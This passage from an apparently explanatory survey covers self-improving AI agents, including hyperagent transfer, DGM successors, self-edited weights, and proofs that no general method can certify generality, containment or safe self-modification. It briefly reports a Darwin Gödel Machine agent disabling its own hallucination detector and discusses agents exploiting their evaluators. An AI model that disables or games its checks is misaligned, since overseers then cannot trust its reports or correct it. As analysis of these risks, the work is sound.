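The team picked one hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robots, choosing those whose descendants had improved a lot within a few generations. These five then ran for 50 iterations on mathematics grading. Their median imp@50 was 0.630, compared with 0.0 for both the starting hyperagent and agents from the hand-adapted DGM.

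A hyperagent's history is a chain of code edits, so the team could undo every edit to one part and keep the edits to the other. This showed which part carried the gain:

| Part transferred | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
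| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the meta agent, and the five runs gave very similar results. This is good evidence that the search had made the meta agent better at improving agents, and that this skill carried over to a new domain.

The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The task agents again began at 0.0 because their output was in the wrong format, so the rise to 0.630 reflects both a corrected format and better grading. The starting meta agent was also a very weak baseline, scoring 0.01 or less in four of five runs. ProofAutoGrader, a grader people wrote for this benchmark, scored 0.670, slightly more than the transferred hyperagents.

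The head start also shrank when the search ran longer. After 200 iterations in which the meta agents could keep changing, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that began with the initial hyperagent reached 0.610. This difference was not significant, so transfer made the search faster but may not have improved the final result.

The team then gave a transferred meta agent ProofAutoGrader to improve, which avoids the format problem. The score on the 100 test tasks rose from 0.670 to 0.700. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601, a modest gain, and that benchmark includes tasks from the search. The new grader was better at recognising partial and almost correct solutions, but recognised fewer of the fully correct ones. The average size of its errors barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.175.

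*Hyperagents* states that these results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations. It says the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason, and suggests letting the tasks evolve along with the agents.

### What the other successors change

Other successors to the DGM change different parts of the process. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine keep the DGM's basic loop of editing and testing. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, a method that removes task scores from the loop. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model edits its own weights instead of its scaffold.

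| System | What it edits | How it decides what to keep or build on |
|---|---|---|
| DGM-H | Scaffold, including the whole editing procedure | Task scores |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Pooled task scores of an agent and its descendants |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Scaffold, after comparing several logs | The same pooled scores |
| ELITE | Scaffold | A model's reading of the code, and checks that the program works |
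| Weight editing | Weights | The model's own tests on practice problems |

**The Huxley-Gödel Machine** decides at each step whether to run one more test or create one more agent. As Liu and colleagues set out the rule, it creates an agent whenever

N^α ≥ V,

where N is the number of tests so far, V is the number of agents and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.6, an archive of 10 agents grows once there have been 47 tests, and an archive of 20 agents once there have been 148.

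To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each agent, based on the pooled test results of the agent and its descendants (its family), and picks the agent with the highest number. If a family has passed 18 of 30 tests, its draws average about 0.59, while a family that has passed 8 of 30 averages about 0.28. The weaker family still gets an occasional turn because the draws are random, but they vary less as test results accumulate.

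**The Mendel Gödel Machine** keeps this rule but changes what an agent sees before it edits itself. Besides the log of one failed task, the agent can see logs from two different tasks, or the log of an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage.

Liu and colleagues justify this with a simple model in which a scaffold has many features and a task fails if any feature it needs is faulty. Suppose a task needs five features and one is faulty. After a single failure, an agent that guesses has a one in five chance of picking the right feature. If another task failed for the same reason and shares only two of those features, the chance is one in two. They prove that comparisons make a successful fix more likely in this model, as long as the evidence is sound. The scaffold they evolved with a small Qwen model also worked with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9% on Polyglot, though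 some of that score must come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself.

**ELITE** prompts a model for seven different improvements to the current agent and builds each one separately. Simple automatic checks discard programs that do not work. The model then reads the remaining versions and combines the compatible changes into one new agent. In one case, it combined a change that let the agent read a command's full output with another that reported whether the command had failed. No agent attempts a benchmark task until the search is over.

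All the searches in this table used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches:

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 |

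ELITE nearly matched its rivals on the tasks used to select them and did better on the other two benchmarks. This suggests that part of what the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine gained was specific to those tasks. A variant of ELITE that tested its seven versions and kept the best one scored higher than ELITE itself on SWE-bench Pro (91.7%) but lower on the other benchmarks (70.0% and 62.0%). This is further evidence, although Ren and colleagues ran the variant only once.

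Without the automatic checks, the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. But passing the checks does not show that an agent has improved. In one run of ten rounds, ELITE accepted five updates, and later testing showed that two of them had made the agent worse.

**Weight editing** could affect everything a model does. Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, its own weights and its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. In each session it could write code to change the weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the result. The software blocked ordinary training. It tested an edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it.

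In the first eight sessions of this kind, the model withdrew its edits in five and submitted an edit in three. The best edit increased a single setting by 0.5 in every layer of one type, which raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The gain came largely from finishing more answers. The original model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and on one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times. The edit seems to have helped the model use mathematical skill it already had.

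The three submitted edits each did better than the one before, but this is not compounding improvement, because every session started from the original weights. If the edits were independent, they would appear in rising order by chance one time in six.

Among smaller versions of the model, the one with 2 billion parameters made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion broke themselves. Someone who had tested only these would probably have concluded that the method does not work. Fan and colleagues recommend that people evaluate every self-edited model for safety and approve it before use.

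Earlier in November, Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators had reported that GPT-6 Astra could edit the weights of other models, in one case raising a small model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that the edited models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. It also quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks Astra probably had this ability only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

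### Whether the skill of improving is unintended generality

The transfer to mathematics grading is probably the best evidence so far that a search can add an ability useful in another domain. The DGM's improvements transferred only among programming tasks, and ASI-Evolve's broader gains came from learning algorithms, which people expect to work on many subjects. DGM-H's selection score covered only paper review and robot rewards, and the test of separate parts showed that the gain came from code that this score measured only indirectly.

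But this generality was intended, since the team designed hyperagents to work in any domain and reserved mathematics grading to test whether they did. Grading proofs is also fairly close to reviewing papers, one of the earlier domains, because both involve reading a text and choosing a label. And much of what the meta agents learned, such as keeping notes and watching for one-sided answers, is ordinary good practice. Comparing them with a meta agent written by a competent engineer would show how much the search added.

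Even so, a company that runs such a search only to get a better paper reviewer might unintentionally end up with a meta agent that is also good at improving other agents. The usual tests could easily miss this. Before their 50 iterations, the transferred hyperagents scored 0.0 on the unrelated task of mathematics grading, the same as the starting agent. A more forgiving scorer would have avoided the format problem, but it would still have measured the task agent, not the meta agent, which had the new skill.

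To detect such a skill, testers would have to let the agent improve itself on tasks outside its original domains, as imp@50 does. This requires many more resources than a single test, and the result depends on which tasks they choose and how many iterations they allow. With a method like ELITE, testers would also have to set up all the capability tests separately, because the search produces no task scores that could show an agent improving.

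## Why no general method predicts what these systems will reach

Designers who let an agent improve itself on new tasks can discover a skill only after the search has produced it. An analytic bound on what the search can reach would be more useful, because they could prove it before the run starts. Such bounds exist for some simple searches.

### A search with a known running time

Runtime analysis is the study of how many candidates an evolutionary algorithm has to evaluate before it first reaches its goal, as *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) explains. Its standard example is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent and one child per step. The candidates are strings of n bits, and the score, called OneMax, is the number of ones. The algorithm starts with a random string and repeats two steps:

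1. It copies the string, flipping each bit with probability 1/n.
2. It keeps the copy if the copy scores at least as high as the original, and otherwise keeps the original.

Suppose m bits are still zero. A step is sure to help if it flips one of them and leaves the other n − 1 bits alone. For any particular bit, the chance of this is (1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 1/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. With m zeros to choose from, the chance of an improvement is at least m/(en), so the average wait is at most en/m steps. Because the score never falls, the search waits at most once for each value of m. Adding up the waits gives

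expected steps ≤ en × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

For 100 bits, the sum in brackets is about 5.19 and the bound is about 1,410 steps. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) uses the same argument about single flips. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) gives a sharper bound of en(1 + ln(n/2)), or 1,335 steps, which accounts for about half the bits being right at the start. An almost exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives 1,069 steps.

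Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, also worked out how much the search time varies between runs. For 100 bits, their result implies that only about one run in a hundred takes more than roughly 2,150 steps. A designer can therefore estimate when the search will finish. The definition of the score already identifies the best string, so nobody needs to predict what the search will find.

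A different score can make the same algorithm extremely slow. Hwang and colleagues mention scores for which the algorithm needs on the order of nⁿ steps, although trying every string takes only 2ⁿ. For example, a score for 100-bit strings might increase with the number of zeros but be highest for the string of all ones. The search soon reaches all zeros and then has to flip all 100 bits in a single step, which happens about once in 10²⁰⁰ steps. Trying every string would take about 10³⁰. This is an extreme case of a deceptive objective, but a designer can still calculate how long the search will take.

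### What the proof assumes

The OneMax proof depends on three things staying fixed, and the systems described so far drop one or more of them:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | Searches that drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | The number of wrong bits never rises | Novelty search, where repeating a behaviour lowers its score, and POET, which keeps adding courses |
| Fixed space | The search needs at most n improvements | Enhanced POET, whose landscapes can become ever more detailed, and agents that write programs of any length |
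| Fixed variation | Every step has the same known chance of flipping a given bit | The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and hyperagents, where each new agent edits code in its own way |

AlphaEvolve comes closer to meeting the assumptions, since its evaluator and language models can stay the same throughout a run. But the proof still requires knowing the chance that a language model will propose an improvement to a given program, which nobody can calculate.

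Dropping an assumption does not guarantee endless growth. By Zhu and Van Roy's definition, an environment is open-ended only if the agent keeps finding useful things to learn. They show that neither unlimited rewards nor infinitely many possible actions are enough to make it so. The failure of one proof also does not mean that all others will fail, so researchers use computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot calculate, to show that no general method can exist.

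### Rice's theorem applied to generality

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem applies to properties of what a program computes, not to how its code looks or how fast it runs.

Applying this to generality requires a definition. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim of generality has no clear meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Suppose, then, that a program counts as general if it can pass a fixed set of tests in many domains, and that G is a program that can. The proof runs as follows:

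1. Assume that someone has a checker that always gives a correct answer, in finite time, to the question "will this program ever become general?"
2. Take any program T that can never become general, and write a new program P that runs T first and then turns into G if T finishes.
3. If T finishes, P becomes general. If T runs forever, P never does.
4. The checker's answer about P therefore reveals whether T finishes.

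Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will finish. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts. Limiting T to programs that can never become general does not make the problem easier, because anyone can run T in a sealed simulation and ignore its output. The checker in step 1 therefore cannot exist.

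Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used almost the same construction for harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021). Their program runs T and then harms people, so a perfect test for harmful programs would also solve the halting problem. They concluded that if a superintelligent machine can carry out any computation, nobody can guarantee its containment. They also argued from Rice's theorem that people may not be able to tell when such a machine has arrived.

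In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) disputes the claim about recognising intelligence. He points out that few people would call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. If speed matters, intelligence depends on more than what a program computes, so Rice's theorem alone does not settle whether a general test for it exists. The same objection seems to apply to Majumdar, who includes limits on time and computing power in the definition but uses a similar argument to conclude that no program can certify generality.

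Fox's objection is weaker when the question is whether a program will *become* general. G might answer every test question within a minute, and P would be just as fast once it had turned into G. Only the time P takes to turn into G has no limit, and that is enough for the proof to work without Rice's theorem.

### What the theorem leaves open

These results apply only to methods that must work for every program, so they do not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the one for OneMax. Alfonseca and colleagues show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyse using "busy beavers", the simple abstract computers that do the most for their size before stopping. One with only five internal states takes 47,176,870 steps to stop, and in 2016 it was still unknown whether about 40 other five-state machines ever stop. No single method can settle such questions for machines of every size,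 but in 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the remaining five-state cases and proved that no five-state machine runs for more than 47,176,870 steps before stopping.

A checker can also be reliable if it is allowed to reject some good programs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automatic gates that decide whether a self-modifying agent may adopt a change. They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a change that runs the gate on the change itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that decides partly by chance also cannot be right at least two thirds of the time on every possible change.

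However, a gate that rejects every change never approves a bad one. In practice, it matters how many useful changes a reliable gate would have to reject, and the theorem doesn't establish that. Moser and colleagues see their construction as a formal counterpart of agents exploiting their evaluators, but undecidability doesn't explain the failure in which a DGM agent disabled its hallucination detector, because that agent never had to work out the detector's verdict on itself.

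Repeated self-modification makes it harder to guarantee that a system will keep a given property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether a property that holds now will survive the next change. This means that no general procedure can certify in advance that self-modifying systems will stay safe through all later changes, though the paper notes that this does not make them unsafe.

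### Machines that always halt

The halting problem arises because some programs run forever. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) therefore propose building AI systems that always stop. They agree with Alfonseca and colleagues that no test works for every possible system, but argue that developers don't need one if they start from components with proven properties and combine them in ways that preserve those properties.

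A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, someone could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output, so the question is decidable. The check is infeasible in practice, because an input of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs instead. A "judge function" checks each output, and the system replaces any that fail with a harmless default. Every output then satisfies the judge, even if nobody has verified the network. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. This is a serious problem for unintended generality, because the designers would have to describe an ability they had not predicted.

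Running a network in a loop, as an agent does, removes the guarantee that the system will stop. A counter that ends the loop after a set number of steps restores that guarantee. Many self-modifying systems already have such a limit, including the DGM, which stopped after 80 iterations. If each part of a run is also limited, questions about what the run will produce become decidable, but Melo and colleagues stress that answering them may remain impractical. They suggest designing systems so that a check takes something like 2⁸⁰ steps instead of 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, the number of states that one megabit of memory can be in.

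### Does open-ended evolution require undecidability?

The proofs based on the halting problem use programs that do not resemble evolution. In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) proved that a strong form of open-ended evolution must itself be undecidable.

Their proof uses descriptive complexity, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses usually has a complexity of about a million bits, because even the shortest program that prints it must contain nearly the whole record.

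In their model, a fixed rule S computes a system's state at each time t from a starting state M₀ and an environment E. The system is adapted if

K(E | state) ≤ ε,

which means that a program of at most ε bits can work out the environment from the state. In their example, an organism has to find food on a grid, and it is adapted if a short set of rules can turn its genetic code into the food's coordinates. The system converges at time δ if it is adapted from then on.

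Suppose a program D can tell, for any time, whether the system has converged by then. Another program could run D for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print the first time for which the answer is yes. That time is δ. The program needs only D, descriptions of S, E and M₀, and a few extra instructions, whose length is a constant c. The shortest description of δ cannot be longer than this program, so

K(δ) ≤ K(D) + K(S) + K(E) + K(M₀) + c.

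A predictable convergence time therefore cannot be much more complex than the system, its environment and the predictor together. If the system, environment and starting state take 10,000 bits to describe and the convergence time has complexity K(δ) = 15,000 bits, the predictor needs at least about 5,000 bits. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also prove that for any computable limit on the predictor's length, some system has a convergence time too complex for any predictor within that limit. Such a system stays unadapted until some other program halts, much like P in the proof about generality.

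Under one definition, a system is open-ended if its complexity always eventually rises above its current level. But a program that prints every possible string in order can meet this condition. Strong open-ended evolution also requires that complexity never fall back far. The measure of complexity must give random strings a low value, so that noise does not count as progress. One such measure, sophistication, splits an object's description into two parts, a program that captures its regularities and the random data that remains, and counts only the program.

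Suppose a program could list the times δ₁, δ₂, … at which a strongly open-ended system is adapted. The program and i would then be enough to describe δᵢ. Infinitely many values of i are random, and for those values nearly all the structure in δᵢ has to come from the program, whose length is fixed. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also show that the complexity of a state closely follows the complexity of the time at which it occurs. The complexity of the adapted states would therefore keep falling back to a low level, which strong open-ended evolution does not allow. So no program can produce the list, and any algorithm can correctly identify only a finite number of the times.

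### How far the result applies to real systems

The model assumes that a system can have infinitely many states, but a real computer has a finite number. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) raises this problem for a related theorem, noting that no finite system can produce unlimited novelty by itself. Further novelty would have to come from outside, which for a self-modifying agent could mean new foundation models, data from the internet or tasks that people set.

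The inequality is also too weak to rule out any predictor for runs of realistic length. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second for a hundred years performs about 3 × 10²⁷ steps in total. Any number up to that size fits in 92 bits, so K(δ) can be only slightly more than that. Describing an agent's code and environment takes far more bits, so the inequality holds automatically. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity of time grows slowly, and reply that one second of real time may correspond to an enormous number of steps. But each additional bit requires twice as many steps.

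Complexity also differs from capability. A state can be adapted in their sense if some short program could extract the environment from it, even if the system never uses that information. If the environment itself can be described in well under ε bits, every state counts as adapted, including an empty one. Conversely, an agent could learn a useful skill that adds little to its complexity.

Their one example of strong open-ended evolution comes from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. At each step, the system finds the program that runs longest before stopping, among all those within a few mutations of the current one. Finding that program requires solving the halting problem, so no computer could run the system. The theorem states a condition for strong open-ended evolution, but nobody has shown that any system people can build would meet the definition of such evolution.

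### Finite runs and computational irreducibility

If a run has a fixed number of steps, designers can in principle always predict its result by simulating the whole run. They would like a shortcut, such as the one for OneMax, which lets anyone say where the search will end without running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, so that finding the outcome takes about as much work as the process itself.

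Any method that reliably predicts what programs will do must, for some programs, take about as long as running them. Suppose a predictor could always tell, in half a million steps, whether a program will print "yes" within its first million steps. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and prints "yes" exactly when the prediction is no. That program would finish well within a million steps, so the prediction would be wrong.

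*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* goes further, claiming that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways. That may be true of some of its behaviour, but it does not follow for every run. For example, a computer that can carry out any computation can add two numbers, and the result is easy to predict.

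Nobody has shown that the DGM's runs are irreducible, but nobody has found a shortcut for predicting them. Fully simulating its $22,000 run on SWE-bench would cost about as much as the run, and the real run could still turn out differently because the models' answers are partly random. Ten simulations would cost $220,000 and give a rough idea of the likely results, but they could easily miss a rare ability.

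Checking everything a computer could do is even harder than simulating one run. Melo and colleagues point out that it takes a much larger computer, and checking that computer would take an even larger one.

Limiting the test makes a gate's task manageable, but the gate can then accept changes that make the system worse. Moser and colleagues prove that, with a limited test and a finite list of proposed changes, trying every proposal will find any that raises the test score. They also construct a series of changes in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score. A-Evolve-Training had a milder version of this problem in its third round, when the internal score jumped but the public score barely moved.

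### Unpredictability by definition

Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness leads to unpredictability more directly. According to *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI*, its novelty condition means that artifacts become less and less predictable to an observer whose knowledge stays fixed. A designer who makes one forecast near the start and never updates it is such an observer. If that forecast stayed equally accurate throughout an endless run, the system would not be open-ended for that designer.

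Because this follows from the definition, it cannot show that any real system is open-ended. A system may also meet the conditions only for a while, which Hughes and colleagues call "finitely open-ended". Their example is AdA, whose behaviour started to level off in novelty after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited variety of its tasks and the size of its neural network.

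Errors that keep growing may also stay small. A loss of 0.1 − 0.1/T rises as T grows but never reaches 0.1. An observer may also know the range of possible artifacts without being able to predict individual ones. For example, a marker that moves one step left or right at random must be within 100 steps of its start after 100 moves.

An observer who keeps watching can also make better forecasts. If they update after every move, the expected squared error for the marker's next position is always 1, however long the run lasts. In other open-ended systems, each new artifact may be harder to predict than the last, even if watching for longer improves the prediction of any given artifact.

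## Limits on growth that can be proved or estimated

Researchers have proved limits on particular kinds of search, or estimated them from economic and biological data, but no single method can predict how capable every self-modifying system will become. Most of this work is about whether growth can go on forever or become explosive. Generality is a separate question, because a system could become competent at most human work before it stops improving.

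### What selection can reach in reasonable time

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which functions evolution can produce in a feasible amount of time. In his model, an organism has a rule that uses n yes-or-no facts about its surroundings to choose a yes-or-no action. Its performance, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the share of situations in which its rule agrees with an ideal rule minus the share in which the two disagree.

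In each generation, the search produces a limited number of mutated rules and estimates their performance from a limited number of situations. It then picks at random among those that are clearly better than the current rule or, if there are none, among those that are about as good. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if the search gets close to perfect performance, whichever function in the class is ideal, and the work grows only polynomially with n. For example, if the work grows like n², doubling n quadruples the work.

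Valiant proved that simple "and" rules are evolvable when all combinations of facts are equally likely. Suppose the ideal rule is to act only if facts 1, 2 and 3 are all true. A rule that always acts is right one time in eight, so its score, the fraction right minus the fraction wrong, is −0.75. Requiring fact 1 raises the score to 0.25, adding fact 2 raises it to 0.75, and adding fact 3 makes the rule perfect. Each improvement is large enough for selection to act on.

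Parity functions are not evolvable. For a parity function, the ideal rule is to act if an odd number of facts in some hidden subset are true. A parity rule based on any other subset agrees with the ideal rule exactly half the time and scores 0, even if the two subsets differ by only one fact. With 100 facts there are about 10³⁰ subsets, and the scores don't help in choosing which to try next.

This limit assumes that the search learns only from overall scores. A learner that can examine individual examples can find the hidden subset with linear algebra, usually from little more than 100 examples. The limit therefore does not apply to agents like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which use the log of a failed task to decide what to change. It also rules out only particular abilities, such as finding hidden parities, which very little human work involves. It does not rule out generality,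 since natural selection produced human intelligence.

### Reachable capacity and the Two-Gate rule

An agent that learns from data can also change the kind of predictor it can learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when such changes destroy the guarantee that learning will work.

The VC dimension of a family of predictors measures its capacity as the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For predictors that output yes whenever a number x is above some threshold, the dimension is 1. For predictors that output yes whenever a polynomial in x of degree d is positive, it is d + 1. An agent that keeps raising the degree can eventually fit any finite set of labels, including random ones, so a good fit is no longer evidence that it has learned anything.

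Their theorem concerns the combined family of all predictors an agent could reach under its own policy for accepting changes. Some fixed number of examples guarantees a nearly best predictor from this family, for any data distribution, if and only if the family's VC dimension is finite. Limiting the dimension of each separate family the agent moves through is not enough, because a family with one predictor has dimension 0, but an agent that moves through endlessly many such families might reach every possible predictor.

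Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule that keeps an agent within the limit. The agent may adopt a change only if it passes both gates:

- **Validation:** the new predictor's error on separate validation data is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** the new family lies inside a reference family that the designers fixed beforehand, with a VC dimension of at most K.

The designers choose the margin τ. The quantity ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any predictor in the reference family. Up to a constant, which the following example sets to 1,

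ε = √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Take K = 97, δ = 5% and n = 250,000. Then ε = √(100/250,000) = 0.02, and with τ = 0.01 a change must reduce the measured error by at least 0.05. Suppose the current predictor has a measured error of 0.30:

| Proposed change | Measured error | In the reference family? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
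| A | 0.27 | Yes | Reject, because the gain is too small |
| B | 0.24 | Yes | Accept |
| C | 0.10 | No | Reject, despite the best score |

B's measured gain is 0.06. Each of the two measurements could be off by 0.02, so the true error has fallen by at least 0.02. Every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best predictor in the reference family has an error of 0.05, the agent can accept at most 25 changes.

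The Two-Gate rule ends growth as measured by error on one fixed task, but it doesn't rule out generality, because the reference family may contain very capable predictors. The guarantee also requires independent examples from an unchanging distribution, training that finds the best fit within each family, and gates that the agent cannot weaken. A search that invents its own tasks doesn't meet the first condition. An agent without the guarantee may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do much better than worst-case theory guarantees.

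The rule would be hard to apply to today's coding agents. The DGM screened most of its agents on 60 tasks or fewer. If each task counts as one example, then even with K = 1 the formula gives ε ≈ 0.26, and a new agent's solve rate would have to exceed its parent's by 52 percentage points. The DGM gained 30 points over its whole run on SWE-bench. The theorem's requirement of finite capacity also restricts programs very little. If an agent can write up to a million characters from a set of 100, its VC dimension is at most about 6.6 million, which meets the requirement, but getting ε down to 0.02 would take about 17 billion validation examples.

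*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) uses a similar idea to predict when growth will level off. It argues that repeated self-modification runs into diminishing returns unless the set of things the agent can become keeps expanding. Edits to the scaffold can expand this set even when the weights are frozen. The paper argues that unlimited growth would also require changes to the weights or architecture, and to the tests.

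### Self-training without an outside signal

Some systems learn from material they generate themselves. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that this does not produce lasting improvement unless something outside the model corrects it.

Suppose a model produces text with distribution Q, and its successor, with distribution R, trains only to predict that text. The successor's expected loss is

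H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the unavoidable uncertainty in the text and D measures how far R is from Q. D is zero when R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. With unlimited data, self-training of this kind stands still.

A system that learns only from its own output loses diversity when data is limited. In a simple model, each generation draws N samples from the previous one and adopts their frequencies as its own distribution. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, then falls by a fraction 1/N per generation on average. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 1,000 generations, and eventually only one output remains.

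A small outside signal can prevent this if it continues for long enough. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes some real data into each generation. If the real share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the model still converges on the real distribution. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their total is too small, and half of the original error remains. These calculations ignore sampling noise. With noise, convergence also requires the samples to grow.

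Besides human text, the signal can come from a proof checker, the rules of a game or the measured speed of a program. AlphaEvolve and the DGM have these other signals, so the argument does not apply to them. It is more relevant to SIMA 2, since both the agent and its judge were built on Gemini. When Zenil and colleagues tested 26 versions of language models on predicting digits, models from the same family tended to make more similar errors than models from different families (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.29). They call this finding exploratory, but it suggests that a judge from the same family may miss the agent's mistakes.

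Chen and colleagues report in their survey that self-improvement consistently works best with formal checkers and worst when a model only assesses itself. The lack of an outside signal therefore limits how far a model can improve by imitating itself, but the starting model may already have broad abilities, so this is not a limit on generality.

### Self-revision within one computational layer

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, by Chien-Ping Lu, proves a limit that holds however often an agent rewrites itself. Lu defines a layer as all the yes-or-no problems that some program could solve using a given set of resources, such as a database. Suppose a computer with those resources can carry out every revision the agent makes, including revisions to the part that proposes revisions. Then any yes-or-no problem that the agent always answers correctly after finitely many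 steps was already in the layer.

One fixed program can simulate a self-modifying agent, apply each revision as the agent would, and return the same answer. Self-revision therefore cannot turn an ordinary program into one that solves the halting problem. However, an agent that gains access to a new outside source of answers could in principle solve a larger class of problems without changing its own code.

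This is a very weak limit in practice, because a layer does not restrict time or memory. An ordinary computer's layer contains every problem that any future AI program could solve on such a computer. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers in a table, which can keep getting faster at a growing range of questions without leaving its layer. The theorem does not rule out generality or endless practical improvement.

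*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a suitably built self-modifying program can turn into any other program through a finite series of edits. But the proof uses a test that accepts every edit in the series. A real search might reject one of those edits or never propose it, so the theorem does not show that a run will produce a general agent.

### Conditions for runaway growth

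Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, ask when capability could become infinite in a finite time. They represent capability by a single number I, and the central case is

dI/dt = a · Iᵖ,

where a sets the speed and p describes how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. If p is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at time

T = I₀¹⁻ᵖ / (a(p − 1)),

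where I₀ is the starting value. With I₀ = 1, a = 0.1 per year and p = 2, that happens after ten years. With p = 1, growth is exponential. Capability is about 2.7 after ten years and 22,000 after a hundred, but it is never infinite. More generally, Jafari and colleagues prove that there is no blow-up if p is at most 1 and a stays bounded.

They also derive ceilings from electricity, cooling, memory and bandwidth. For example, physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A one-gigawatt data centre could therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second, a rate far above that of existing chips. In their model, a firm cap on power does not by itself rule out a blow-up. The proof also requires growth to rise no more than roughly in proportion to capability.

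These results assume that one number can describe capability and that its relationship to growth stays within known bounds. Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating p from past data, but a value measured this year may not hold after a change in method. Their proposed capability measure also does not fit the theory well. It depends on how close test errors are to their lowest possible values, so it cannot become infinite if those minimums are correct.

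Growth can continue without end even if a blow-up is ruled out, as the exponential case shows. We learn even less about generality from ruling out a blow-up, because a system could pass every level of human ability while its growth was slowing down.

### Whether compute limits software-only growth

Economists ask a more practical version of this question. If AI could do the work of AI researchers, would research speed up explosively without more chips, or would the shortage of computing power for experiments hold it back? Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model the quality of algorithms, A, as

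dA/dt = θ · Aᵠ · F(K, L)^λ,

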